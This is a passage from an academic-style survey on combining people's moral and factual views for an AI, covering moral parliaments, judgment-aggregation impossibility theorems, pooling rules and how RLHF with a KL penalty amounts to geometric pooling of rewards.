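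Trading can do more for the theories than either method of drawing. If the delegates consider both of Hänni and Popper's option sets in one session before the news, those for theory 1 can concede the first set in return for a 90% chance of their favourite in the second. This deal is worth 0.9 to theory 1 and 0.55 to theory 2, compared with 0.75 and 0.5 from drawing without a deal. Once the news has arrived, only one set is left, and the two groups can't trade because they want opposite things from it.

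The delegates could instead trade across sessions if they trusted one another to keep promises, but new moral evidence makes such promises hard to interpret. Suppose the utilitarian delegates give way today in return for support next month, and in the meantime a new argument halves the number of delegates who owe them that support. Requiring the new parliament to honour the deal in full would leave it partly bound by credences the AI no longer has, but without that requirement the delegates have little reason to concede anything today.

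Voting also creates a problem when the AI learns about its options one at a time. Newberry and Ord give the standard example, in which three theories each have a credence of one third.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | Best | Worst | Second |
| Option B | Second | Best | Worst |
| Option C | Worst | Second | Best |

In votes between two options, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two thirds to one third. If the AI hears of A and B first, it chooses A, then switches to C when it hears of C. If it hears of B and C first, it chooses B, then switches to A when it hears of A. When the most popular option wins and the delegates make no deals, the AI takes the option it hears of last, so a person who controls the order in which it hears of the options controls the decision.

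### When the news is moral

My Favourite Theory avoids most of these difficulties with facts. It gives one theory all the weight, and a single theory that ranks gambles by expected value recommends the same acts before and after factual news. (My Favourite Option does not share this advantage. Suppose three theories have credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. In state 1, only the first recommends $a$ over $b$, and in state 2, only the second recommends $b$ over $a$. After the news, the AI would choose $b$ in state 1 and $a$ in state 2. Beforehand, each theory permits only its own best plan, so the AI would choose the first theory's plan, which is $a$ in both.)

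Moral evidence is different because it can change the AI's credences in the moral theories themselves. Suppose an AI has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in the rights-based theory, and then learns of the intuition against the transplant. If it kept both theories, its credence in utilitarianism falls to 0.27 and it now favours the rights-based theory. If it discarded the rights-based theory when it chose utilitarianism, its credence in utilitarianism is already 1, and neither this evidence nor any later argument can change that.

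An AI that keeps its credences may act on a theory it knows it is about to abandon. Newberry and Ord describe someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten varieties, and 10% in egoism. Egoism is their favourite theory, since each variety of utilitarianism has only 9%. Suppose they are about to hear an argument that will show which variety is right if any of them is. If egoism is true, the argument is equally likely to point to any of the ten. Whichever variety it supports will rise to 90%, while egoism stays at 10%. If they act before hearing the argument, they will follow egoism, even though they know they will favour a variety of utilitarianism afterwards.

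Gustafsson, who had earlier defended the rule, shows in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) that changing one's favourite in this way can be worse by the standards of every theory. In the example, a person gives two theories equal credence and knows that a newly published paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but doesn't know which one. The argument will raise the person's credence in that theory to, say, 0.6. If it supports theory 1, the person will face a choice between going up, which is worth 5 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2, and going down, which is worth 4 on both. If it supports theory 2, the choice will be the same but with the two theories' values swapped.

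An agent following My Favourite Theory goes up in either case. If theory 1 is true, the argument has a 0.6 chance of supporting it, so this plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on theory 1 and, by symmetry, 3.4 on theory 2. But going down regardless of the argument's result is worth 4 on both. In general, if the argument raises the favoured theory's credence to $1/2 + \epsilon$, going up is worth $3 + 4\epsilon$, which is below 4 whenever $\epsilon$ is less than a quarter. The comparison needs no exchange rate between the theories because it is made on each theory separately.

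The news about ethics also determines which choice the person faces, which may seem odd. Gustafsson grants this and gives a more complicated case without that feature, but the simpler one is enough to compare the rules.

| Procedure | Expected value on each theory |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory, after the argument | 3.4 |
| Variance rescaling, after the argument | 3.4 |
| Nash bargaining or a fresh draw, after the argument | 3.64 |
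| A single draw, before the argument | 3.7 |
| Nash bargaining or variance rescaling over plans, before the argument | 4 |

For Nash bargaining, the breakdown point is the worst available outcome according to each theory. Gustafsson extends the objection to variance rescaling, which does as badly as My Favourite Theory here because each choice has only two options. Maximising expected choiceworthiness, with the units as given, recommends going down, both before and after the argument.

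By the standards of both theories, drawing a single delegate before hearing the argument is better (3.7) than drawing one afterwards (3.64). All the delegates would therefore vote to draw first, although the argument is good evidence and takes no effort to hear. This is because the argument gives each theory more delegates exactly when that theory has less at stake. If each theory had the same amount at stake in both cases, waiting would be better, because the chance of drawing a delegate for the true theory would rise from 0.5 to 0.52.

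The value of moral information is also an open question for a related proposal in Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022). Each theory's agent receives a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in that theory, and the agents then bargain. Suppose an AI has £100 and credence 0.5 in utilitarianism, and moral evidence is about to lower that credence to 0.2. The utilitarian agent gets £50 if the AI divides the money before the evidence arrives and £20 if it waits. Taking back the extra £30 later would make early shares worth less in any bargain, since no agent could count on keeping them.

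Hänni and Popper point out that permanently committing to one moral theory avoids Gustafsson's objection, because no other plan can be better by that theory's standards. But the AI then gains consistency by refusing to learn about ethics. Most designers would find that unacceptable, especially if the AI committed when it had only slightly more credence in that theory than in the others.

### Bargaining once, or accepting inconsistency

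Newberry and Ord note that the parliament avoids sequences of choices that are worse on every theory if the delegates settle all of a person's possible decisions in a single session. Jenny then gets her 9 units on both theories, and the delegates can include a response to every report they foresee.

Bargaining over all decisions together makes the problem too complex for anyone to solve. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the bargaining approach, because any practical version must limit which decisions it covers, and any limit looks arbitrary. Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids this difficulty if the theories treat the decisions as separable, since solving them one by one then gives the same answer. The table of contents of Plant's essay, published by the Happier Lives Institute, also lists how grand the bargains should be as an open question. Newberry and Ord would leave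 the scope to common sense and convene the parliament for decisions with real moral stakes and fairly well-defined options. That may be enough for one person's everyday choices, but when an AI acts for people who disagree, whoever decides which matters are bargained over together has considerable power over the result.

Moral evidence makes a single session harder still. The delegates can agree on responses to arguments they foresee, but the most important arguments may be ones nobody has thought of. They could instead agree on a general procedure for changing the number of delegates, but then later parliaments will need to bargain too.

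The other reply is to accept some inconsistency to avoid fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the danger with someone who is almost sure that insects cannot suffer. About $10^{19}$ insects are alive at any time, so even a credence of one in a billion that they can suffer might lead a person who maximises expected choiceworthiness to spend nearly all their money and energy on insects. In a parliament, the view that insects can suffer would get a billionth of the delegates, however high the stakes.

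Newberry and Ord argue that this protection almost necessarily brings inconsistency. They rely on Beckstead's result that, under empirical uncertainty, every approach is either reckless about tiny chances of huge payoffs, too timid about them, or intransitive, like the votes between A, B and C. They also say that, because the number of delegates depends only on credence, a theory cannot take over by implying that everything is urgent, and separate sessions cannot reflect that one decision matters more than another.

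This reply is stronger for voting than for Nash bargaining, which does not rule out fanaticism. Under Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's condition, a theory with 1% credence can get its way completely if a breakdown in bargaining would be bad enough for the other side. Suppose that, on the theory with 99% credence, conceding is 1 unit worse than its preferred option and breakdown is 1,000 units worse than conceding. If breakdown is no worse on the 1% theory than the 99% theory's preferred option, the Nash solution is to concede. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness is better than bargaining, and they regard fanaticism as the most plausible ground for disagreeing.

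A designer who prefers bargaining can still avoid some of the losses without planning for everything. In Hänni and Popper's example, only two reports were possible, and a plan covering both was enough to move the result from (0.75, 0.5) to (1, 0.5). An AI that knows a test result or a court ruling is due next week can have its delegates bargain now over what to do in each case, and leave its other decisions for a later session.

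## 2021 to 2026: impossibility results and the case for letting the orders differ

Stakeholders who cannot put a number on their moral beliefs may still be able to vote on principles. A vote contains no credences to conditionalize, but people change their votes when they learn something, so an AI can still combine the votes before or after people learn the evidence. Dietrich and List (2024), in *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation*, ask whether the two orders can give the same result for yes-or-no judgments. Their main theorem, first posted online in 2021, is more discouraging than the results about credences. Yang asks whether the two orders should give the same result at all.

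### Three people vote on fish farming

Suppose Mia, Omar and Ruth vote on three claims: that fish can suffer, that an animal's ability to suffer is enough to make farming it wrong, and that fish farming is wrong. The only inconsistent combination of votes is to accept the first two claims and reject the third.

At first, Mia, Omar and Ruth all deny that fish can suffer. Mia also rejects the principle, but she opposes fish farms because they pollute rivers. Omar accepts the principle but thinks it doesn't apply to fish, and he has no objection to the farms. Ruth rejects all three claims. Then they learn that fish can suffer. Each changes as few votes as needed to stay consistent and, given a choice of which to change, keeps their view of the principle.

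| Suffering, principle, wrongness | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | no, no, yes | yes, no, yes |
| Omar | no, yes, no | yes, yes, yes |
| Ruth | no, no, no | yes, no, no |
| Majority of current votes | no, no, no | yes, no, yes |
| Majority before the news, then revised | no, no, no | yes, no, no |

The votes come from an example by Dietrich and List, who use letters in place of the claims about fish. If the three people revise their votes first, a majority holds that fish farming is wrong. If the AI takes the majority view first and then revises it, it only has to add that fish can suffer, and it goes on treating fish farming as permissible. Omar changes his mind about the farms because of his principle, but the majority had rejected that principle, so the merged view gives the AI no reason to make the same change.

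### Why other voting rules fail too

The theorem covers any method of revision under which people accept what they learn, change nothing if they had already accepted it, and never turn a complete and consistent set of judgments into an incomplete or inconsistent one. The claims under dispute must also include three or more that are inconsistent together but would be consistent if any one were dropped. "Fish can suffer", the principle and "fish farming is permissible" form such a set, and almost any real dispute contains one.

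Dietrich and List then place five conditions on the voting rule:

- It gives a result for every combination of complete and consistent judgments.
- It does not give the same result whatever people think.
- Extra support for a claim that the group accepts never makes the group reject it.
- It does not simply accept whatever some fixed set of people all accept. (This excludes dictatorship, where the set has one member, and the unanimity rule, where it has everyone.)
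- Whether the group accepts a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and in the same way for every claim. Dietrich and List call this systematicity.

No rule that meets all five conditions commutes with any such method of revision. Majority voting meets them, and so does any rule that accepts a claim when its votes reach a fixed threshold short of unanimity. Requiring two thirds of the votes instead of half would therefore not make the rule commute with revision.

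The proof is short for majority voting among three people. Suppose Mia denies only that fish can suffer, Omar denies only the principle, and Ruth denies only that fish farming is permissible. Each claim has two votes, so the majority accepts all three, although they are jointly inconsistent. Now everyone learns that fish can suffer. If the AI combines the votes first, the evidence changes nothing, because the majority already accepted that claim. If people revise first, Mia must accept it too and, to stay consistent, give up either the principle or the permissibility of fish farming. Whichever she gives up then has only one vote, so the majority rejects it, and the two orders give different results.

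The two orders can lead to opposite verdicts even without the inconsistent majority in this proof. They did so in the earlier vote, where the majority view was consistent before and after the news.

### Voting on reasons instead of verdicts

Dietrich and List consider systematicity the most controversial of the five conditions, and dropping it is the most useful way out of the theorem. A premise-based rule takes votes only on some basic claims, the premises, and deduces the other judgments from them. People must revise the same way, changing their premises first and then working out what follows.

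The two orders then give the same result if learning the same thing twice has no further effect and the group accepts any premise that everyone accepts. Each piece of news either leaves everyone's view of a premise unchanged or gives everyone the same view of it, so it doesn't matter whether the group votes on the premise before or after the news.

For fish farming, the AI could add a third premise, that the farms face some other decisive objection, such as pollution. Fish farming is then wrong if fish can suffer and the principle holds, or if there is another decisive objection. Otherwise it is permissible. After the news, all three people accept that fish can suffer, but only Omar accepts the principle and only Mia accepts the other objection. The group therefore concludes that fish farming is permissible, and it reaches the same conclusion if it votes before the news and then revises.

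But two of the three people now think fish farming is wrong. The AI overrules them because their reasons differ, much as geometric pooling overruled Acme's directors when they agreed about a bet for different reasons. A person who cares mainly about the verdict will find this hard to accept.

Premise-based revision also has trouble with testimony. Suppose Mia, Omar and Ruth learn from a source they trust that fish farming is wrong, but not why. The method allows them to ignore this, because it is evidence about a conclusion and they build their conclusions only from their premises. Much moral evidence is like this. For example, the foundation head who consults philosophers about hens learns what most of them think, but not which argument persuaded them.

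Majority voting can commute with revision if people's views are similar enough in structure. Dietrich and List show this for an odd number of people when the claims can be arranged from left to right so that each person accepts one unbroken stretch of them, and people revise by shifting that stretch as little as possible. The majority view is then always the complete view of one person in the middle, so revising it is the same as letting that person revise. These conditions might hold for a dispute about how strict a single rule should be, but they are less likely to hold when people disagree about several principles at once.

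### What the experts' new views leave out

The theorem is a problem only if the two orders should agree, and Yang argues that sometimes they should not. In the outbreak example, Alice had given any outbreak a probability of only 0.1. The client she and Bob advise gives "mild" a probability of 1/2 by updating first, but 1/11 by combining first.

Yang thinks both answers can be reasonable, because only a client who combines first knows that Alice predicted poorly and so has a reason to trust her less.

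Alice's weight of 1/11 follows from taking both experts' probabilities at face value, which gives Bob ten times her weight because he was certain. If Bob is certain of most things, being right once is weak evidence of good judgement. A client who knew this could reasonably give Alice a weight between 1/11 and 1/2.

Yang's second thought experiment concerns what the experts would have believed if the evidence had been different. Alice and Bob disagree about whether their client is healthy. They order a test that both think is equally likely to give result $g$ or result $b$. The result is $g$, and Alice's credence that the client is healthy becomes 0.9 and Bob's becomes 0.8. If the result had been $b$, Alice's credence would have been 0.5 and Bob's 0. A client who knew beforehand how each expert would respond to each result could see that both regard $g$ as good news.

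A client who hears only "0.9" and "0.8" cannot see that. Alice might have said 0.9 whatever the test showed, which would cast doubt on her expertise. Both experts might even have been certain of good health after $b$, which would make $g$ bad news. Linear pooling gives 0.85 in either order, because the experts agreed on the probability of $g$. But a client who is cautious about missing information could reasonably be more pessimistic after hearing only the final figures. Similarly, if two ethicists report credences of 0.9 and 0.8 in a rights-based theory after hearing an argument, an AI cannot tell from those figures whether the argument supported the theory or the ethicists would have believed it anyway.

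A credence also may not show how much evidence someone already has. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses of a coin and Beatrice has seen 3 in 10. Both put the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.3, so any average of their views is also 0.3. Suppose the next ten tosses all land heads. If each of them simply goes by the proportion of heads they have seen, Ahmed moves to 40 out of 110, or 0.36, and Beatrice to 13 out of 20, or 0.65. If none of their earlier tosses were the same, their combined evidence gives 43 out of 120, or 0.36. An AI that had recorded only the pooled 0.3 could not work out how far to revise it.

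Babic and colleagues recommend combining people's evidence instead of their credences, and subtracting any evidence they share. That works for coin tosses but is harder for moral views, since few people could list the experiences behind a credence of 0.7 in utilitarianism, or say which of them other stakeholders share. An AI could at least ask people how they would respond to particular arguments before it presents those arguments.

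### A theorem that leaves only a dictator

Yang also proves that the demand for the two orders to agree is very restrictive. The setting is a decision-maker who takes probabilities from several experts but uses their own utilities, so the experts cannot agree merely because their differing tastes cancel out their differing beliefs. The rule for combining the experts' beliefs must meet two conditions:

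- Pareto: if one option is at least as good as another by every expert's probabilities, the decision-maker ranks it at least as high.
- Monotonicity: if every expert changes their mind in a way that makes an option look at least as good as before, the decision-maker values it at least as highly as before.

With at least four possible states of the world, the only rules that meet both conditions and give the same result in either order are dictatorships, in which the decision-maker always adopts the same expert's beliefs. Earlier theorems had shown this for linear pooling. Yang's result also covers decision-makers who have no single set of probabilities, such as those who judge each option by the most pessimistic of several averages.

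This is consistent with the theorems in which geometric pooling commutes with learning and nobody is a dictator, because geometric pooling violates both of Yang's conditions, Pareto and monotonicity. It violated Pareto when it made Acme's board decline a bet that every director wanted, and monotonicity when the pooled credence in virtue ethics rose although A's and B's both fell. Together, the two conditions imply that an option's value to the decision-maker depends only on how good each expert expects it to be.

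The theorems about geometric pooling require much less agreement with the experts than Yang's condition does. Dietrich's minimal Pareto condition, for example, applies only when people have the same probabilities for everything, whereas Yang's applies whenever they all rank two options the same way, whatever their reasons. A designer who wants the order not to matter, and doesn't want a dictator, has to accept an AI that sometimes goes against a ranking everyone shares.

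Stewart and Ojea Quintana propose keeping the whole range of averages. This range is the same in both orders, but the choices it leads to may differ, so the AI still faces the problem when it has to choose. An AI might, for instance, judge each plan by its worst expected value across the range. In the running example, once A and B have had the intuition against the transplant, this AI rejects the utilitarian act, because by B's credence the act is 0.76 units worse than the alternative.

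But suppose the AI plans before it knows whether the intuition will occur. If it doesn't occur, the AI will make a different choice, which is 0.5 units worse than the alternative on utilitarianism and 8 units better on the rights-based theory. That part of the plan is worth 0.64 × (−0.5) + 0.04 × 8, or 0, by A's starting credences and 1.2 by B's. Planning to do the utilitarian act if the intuition does occur raises A's figure to 0.32 and lowers B's to 0.68. This raises the lower of the two figures from 0 to 0.32, so the AI plans an act that it will reject if the intuition occurs.

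The other response is to question Pareto. Yang discusses an objection from Bommier and co-authors, which can be restated for moral theories. Suppose an act is 1 unit better than doing nothing on utilitarianism and on the rights-based theory, but 2 units worse on virtue ethics. If all the stakeholders are certain of utilitarianism, the AI might trust them and go ahead. If half are certain of utilitarianism and half of the rights-based theory, they all still expect the act to be 1 unit better. But at least half of them must be wrong about ethics despite being certain, so the AI might take virtue ethics more seriously and do nothing. Yang replies that this is less of a worry when the decision-maker has good reason to trust the panel, but few people would say that about any panel on moral theory.

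### Evidence that everyone found equally likely

Yang proposes requiring the two orders to agree only when everyone had given the evidence the same probability, since such evidence does not favour one expert's record over another's. With at least four states, a rule that satisfies Pareto and monotonicity meets this weaker requirement exactly when it is linear pooling with fixed weights.

To see why, suppose everyone gives an event a probability of 1/2. Each expert's value for a plan is then the average of the plan's value to them if the event happens and if it doesn't. If the orders agree, the decision-maker's value must also be the average of their values in the two cases. So the rule for combining the experts' values must preserve these averages for any plan, experts and probability, and only a weighted average of the experts' values does that.

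Taking the median instead, which limits the influence of extreme views, fails the test. In an example adapted from Yang, Alice is certain that a patient is healthy, while Bob and Carol each think the probability is 1/2. Bob believes that a medical test will be positive if and only if the patient is healthy, and Carol believes that it will be positive if and only if the patient is ill. All three give a positive result a probability of 1/2, and their median credence that the patient is healthy is also 1/2. But Alice and Bob would be certain that the patient is healthy after a positive result, and Alice and Carol would be certain of it after a negative one. An AI that follows the median can therefore foresee that it will become certain the patient is healthy, whatever the result.

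Gordienko and colleagues reach a similar position by restricting what people learn. In their political case, the three people agree about population ageing, the probability that tax revenue is sufficient, and the probability that both claims are true. Gordienko and colleagues call such a set of claims the common ground. They call learning only from the common ground "fair learning", because everyone starts equally confident in what the group is about to learn. Under fair learning, linear pooling gives the same result in either order.

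People must agree on combinations of the claims as well as on each claim separately. Otherwise, learning about ageing would leave them with different credences about tax revenue, and the next piece of news could make the two orders give different results. In the example, learning about ageing moves everyone's credence in sufficient revenue from 0.4 to 0.43. When they then learn that revenue is not sufficient, their credences in the need for new immigration policies become 0.875, 0.875 and 0.5. These average 0.75, the same result as averaging at the start and updating twice.

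Gordienko and colleagues suggest that impossibility results like Dietrich and List's arise when learning is not fair in this sense. The votes on fish farming are a counterexample, because shared probabilities remove the difference between the two orders for averages but not for votes. Mia, Omar and Ruth all began by denying that fish can suffer. They could all have had the same credence that fish can suffer, say 0.3, and the majority would still have reached different verdicts in the two orders.

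People in a moral dispute will often disagree about the probability of the evidence. A and B could not agree on it in the running example, which had only two theories. Agreement is slightly easier with more theories. Suppose A's credences in utilitarianism, the rights-based theory and virtue ethics are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, while B's are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. They will give a piece of evidence the same probability only if it is equally likely under utilitarianism and virtue ethics. An argument against the rights-based theory might meet that condition, but evidence that helps to decide between utilitarianism and virtue ethics, the two theories they disagree about, cannot. With still more theories, the differences may cancel out by chance, but a designer cannot count on that.

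Stakeholders agree more easily on facts, especially if they rely on the same published forecasts. Even then, the two sides of a moral dispute often disagree about the facts that matter most, such as whether fish can suffer.

Near agreement on the probability of the evidence may be enough for a single decision. If A and B had assigned probabilities of 0.45 and 0.5 to the intuition against the transplant, instead of 0.32 and 0.68, and their final credences had stayed the same, the gap between the two orders would have been about 0.012 instead of 0.079. But such differences compound over many pieces of evidence, as they do with likelihood-adjusted weights.

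Past predictions can matter even when everyone in a group of experts gave an event the same probability. Yang compares two experts who were certain of an outbreak with two who each gave it a probability of 0.1. After the outbreak, the second pair could hold the same views as the first. A client who remembers how much the outbreak surprised the second pair may trust both of those experts less and prefer to be cautious. Yang concedes that even the paper's weakest requirement rules out this response.

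### The threat of sure losses

The usual objection to letting the orders differ is that someone could exploit the group. *Social Epistemology*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Cailin O'Connor, Sanford Goldberg and Alvin Goldman, notes that groups that average their credences can typically be led into a Dutch book. Dietrich raises the same objection to groups that average both beliefs and values.

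An AI can lose value by having inconsistent credences in utilitarianism, even though nobody can settle a bet on whether the theory is true. In the running example, an AI that has averaged A's and B's views expects its credence in utilitarianism to be 0.2 if the intuition occurs. At that credence, the utilitarian act is 0.2 units worse than the alternative, so the AI would give up 0.1 units to rule out the act in that case, perhaps by agreeing to cancel a contract. When the intuition occurs, the AI averages A's and B's new credences and gets 0.279, which makes the act 0.12 units better than the alternative. It gives up another 0.1 units to reinstate the contract, so it ends up with the same contract and 0.2 units less than it started with.

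Yang points out that this inconsistency arises only if the decision-maker treats the early average as their belief before the evidence and the new average as their belief after it. A client who first consults Alice and Bob after the outbreak never believed the early average, so no one can exploit a conflict between the two. A client who knew the earlier probabilities can keep them in mind and adjust the experts' weights. The answers of 1/2 and 1/11 reflect what the client knows, and neither client has to violate Bayes' rule.

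A fully Bayesian client would go further and treat each expert's opinion as evidence. According to the encyclopedia, the client would then need to know how likely each expert was to form a given opinion in each possible state of the world, which is impractical in real cases. For moral theories, this would mean estimating how likely Mia was to become a utilitarian if utilitarianism is true.

An AI that goes back to equal weights after every piece of evidence is still exposed to losses, but it can limit them without changing how it pools views. If it foresees that it will want the contract back, it can refuse to pay to cancel it. It may then miss some good opportunities to commit itself in advance, but it does not have to pay everyone who offers it a commitment.

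Betting arguments also support rules other than geometric pooling. *A Dutch Book argument for linear pooling* (2018) uses one to defend averaging, and the Acme case shows why a board might want to average. With geometric pooling, the board would think $18,500 a fair price for a bet that pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds, so it would sell one for $19,000. Every director thinks the bet is worth about $20,600 and so expects the company to lose money on the sale.

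Elkin, in *Regret Averse Opinion Aggregation*, argues that a group should not trade at prices its members regret, and shows that linear pooling fails this test too. If A gives a claim a probability of 0.8 and B gives it 0.2, their average makes 50 cents a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true, but B thinks the bet is worth only 20 cents. These arguments conflict because they are about different losses: those the group is certain to suffer over time, those all its members expect, and those any one member expects. An AI that acts for people who disagree cannot avoid all three, so the threat of a sure loss is one of several drawbacks to weigh.

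### When the poor predictor is a stakeholder

Yang's case for trusting Alice less assumes that the client is asking her for advice. Yang notes in a footnote that if a benevolent planner were instead deciding on behalf of Alice and Bob, it might be unfair to penalise Alice for her poor prediction. The penalty makes more sense when the decision-maker is choosing for themselves or for people outside the panel.

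As in the running example, a client who wants the truth has reason to combine first, and a planner who represents people has reason to update first. Some stakeholders both advise the AI and are represented by it. Separate weights let an AI discount Alice's forecasts but not her interests, but her moral views are harder to divide this way. Her credence in utilitarianism could be advice about what is right or part of what the AI is supposed to represent, and the AI needs to know which before it can decide whether an unexpected intuition should reduce her influence.

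Dietrich and List describe a democratic principle that suits the planner. The group's judgments at any time should depend on its members' judgments at that time, and always in the same way. An AI that combines once and then updates the result breaks this principle as soon as any news arrives. An AI that waits to combine until all the news is in has no collective view in the meantime. If the news never stops, it has to combine at an arbitrary point, such as the seventh piece of news in Dietrich and List's example.

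They take this as a reason to want the two orders to agree, so that a group can combine its members' views at every stage and still learn rationally. When the orders cannot agree, the same principle favours consulting people again after each piece of news, even though the AI's collective view will then sometimes change in ways that no single rational person's would. Once Mia and Omar know that fish can suffer, both think fish farming is wrong. An AI that had combined the votes beforehand would tell them it is permissible, because it relied on a vote that Omar has since changed.

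## 2018 to 2026: where AI training and deployment fix the order

The stage at which developers merge people's views determines whether an AI learns a piece of evidence before or after combining them. Developers can merge the labels people give to examples, the value functions fitted to those labels, the trained models, or the choices those models make in use. Evidence that arrives after the merger can change only the merged view. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) trace such stages from the decision to build a system to its behaviour in use, and observe that a few people usually make the important choices.

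### Merging before deployment

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built an early system that combines people's moral preferences to make decisions for self-driving cars. They used 18 million answers from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website where people choose between two accidents. The system fits a model of each visitor's preferences, based on features such as the number and age of the victims, and then merges all the models into one. In an emergency, the car uses the merged model to predict how the visitors would rank the available options, then applies a voting rule to choose one.

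The merger determines the result of the last step, although that step looks like a vote held after the car has seen the situation. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, for two standard kinds of preference model, the option with the highest typical utility in the merged model wins or ties for first place. This holds for any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support.

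If the voters' values are fixed and they would all accept what the car's sensors report, merging their values early need not matter, because a fixed weighted sum of utilities gives the same result whether the shared facts are learned before or after merging. Merging early does matter if the situation would have changed the voters' minds. Szabo and Modgil imagine a simulation in which a car in a tunnel must either kill three pedestrians or swerve into the wall, which would probably kill its passenger. People judge that it should swerve. In a real tunnel, the car might have room to slide along the wall, possibly injuring the passenger and seriously injuring one pedestrian. Given that option, people may no longer think morality requires sacrificing the passenger. A model that gives each outcome a fixed utility cannot represent this change, because adding a third outcome never affects how it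 compares the other two.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) uses Moral Machine data to compare merging countries' views early with merging them late. The late method fits a model to each country's answers and has these models vote on every decision. The early method picks the option with the highest utility in a single combined model. The countries' models could learn from new evidence before voting, but the experiment provides none, so it compares ways of merging without testing whether to merge before or after learning.

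Developers of language models usually merge views earlier still. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of responses, and the developers fit a single reward model, which scores responses, to everyone's comparisons. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this method treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a shared judgement. Many developers merge the views even earlier, by replacing the annotators' labels for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model.

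Constitutional AI, which judges a model's outputs against written principles, moves the merging of people's views to the drafting of those principles. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, points out that both methods reconcile people's preferences once, before training the model to act on them. Halpern and colleagues add that someone must still use judgment when the principles conflict. Drafters can instruct a model to weigh new moral arguments, but the model then weighs them on behalf of the drafters' compromise, and nobody learns how each person who shaped it would have responded.

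### Why averaging rewards amounts to geometric pooling

Training on a merged reward has a close connection to pooling. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model near the one it started from. For a given prompt, write $\mu(y)$ for the probability that the starting model gives to response $y$, $r(y)$ for the reward, and $\beta$ for the temperature, which sets the strength of the penalty. Training then looks for the probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

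$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $\pi$ has moved from $\mu$. At the best $\pi$, shifting a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so $r(y) - \beta\log(\pi(y)/\mu(y))$ must be the same for every response. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\mu(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

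where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. *EXACT* (2026) sets out this derivation and shows that the solution is unique.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model in place of the old credences and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ in place of the likelihood. The proof that geometric pooling commutes with learning therefore carries over. Suppose developers tune a separate model to each stakeholder's reward $r_i$, from the same starting model and at the same temperature, and then pool the models geometrically with weights $w_i$ that sum to one. Before rescaling, the score of response $y$ is

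$$\prod_i \left(\mu(y)\,e^{r_i(y)/\beta}\right)^{w_i} = \mu(y)\,e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(y)/\beta}.$$

The right side is what they would get by averaging the rewards and tuning one model to the average.

Suppose a model can answer a medical question fully or cautiously, and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. Stakeholder A's reward is 2 units higher for the full answer than for the cautious one, stakeholder B's is 1 unit lower for the full answer, and the temperature is 1. A trial then shows that patients often misread full answers, and A and B each lower their reward for the full answer by 1 unit.

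| Probability of the full answer | Before the trial | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Model tuned to A | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Model tuned to B | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| One model tuned to the average reward | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Geometric pool of A's and B's models | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Linear mixture, if A's and B's models are retuned separately | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Linear mixture, if it is retuned as a whole | 0.57 | 0.33 |

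A developer makes a linear mixture by picking A's model or B's at random for each question. After the trial, the mixture's probability of a full answer is 0.43 if the developer retunes the two models and mixes them again, but 0.33 if the developer retunes the mixture itself. The geometric pool gives 0.38 in either order.

In this example, A and B respond to the trial in the same way. If A had lowered the reward by 2 units and B had not lowered it at all, the merged model would still need a change of 1 unit, the average of the two. But the developers would have to consult A and B again to find that average, so merging early doesn't reduce consultation when people respond differently.

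The stakeholders need not share a starting model. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows that penalizing the average divergence from several starting models has the same effect as penalizing divergence from their geometric pool. Averaging the rewards as well gives the geometric pool of the separately tuned models. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) reports that nobody has tested this in practice with more than two starting models.

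### What breaks the equality

Tuning stakeholders' models at different temperatures changes both the stakeholders' relative weights and the pooled model's response to later evidence. A stakeholder's reward enters the geometric pool with weight $w_i/\beta_i$. If A and B have equal weights but temperatures of 0.5 and 2, A's reward counts four times as heavily as B's. When both rewards change by the same amount, retuning the two models and pooling them again multiplies that change by 1.25 (half of 1/0.5 plus half of 1/2). Retuning the pooled model instead gives the same result only at a temperature of 1/1.25, or 0.8. At the average of the two temperatures, 1.25, the pooled model would respond too weakly.

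Language models also produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that samples the next token from the weighted sum of separately tuned models' logits. Logits are log-probabilities up to a constant, so this is geometric pooling of the models' probabilities for the next token, not for the whole response.

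Pooling models token by token can give a very different result from pooling their whole responses. Suppose two models both begin an answer with "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and agree on how to continue after "yes". After "no", one continues with "never" 90% of the time and "not yet" 10% of the time, while the other does the reverse. Pooling token by token leaves the probability of "yes" at 0.5. Pooling whole responses raises it to 0.625, because the models' disagreement over how to continue after "no" lowers the total score of "no", just as dividing a moral theory lowered its pooled credence.

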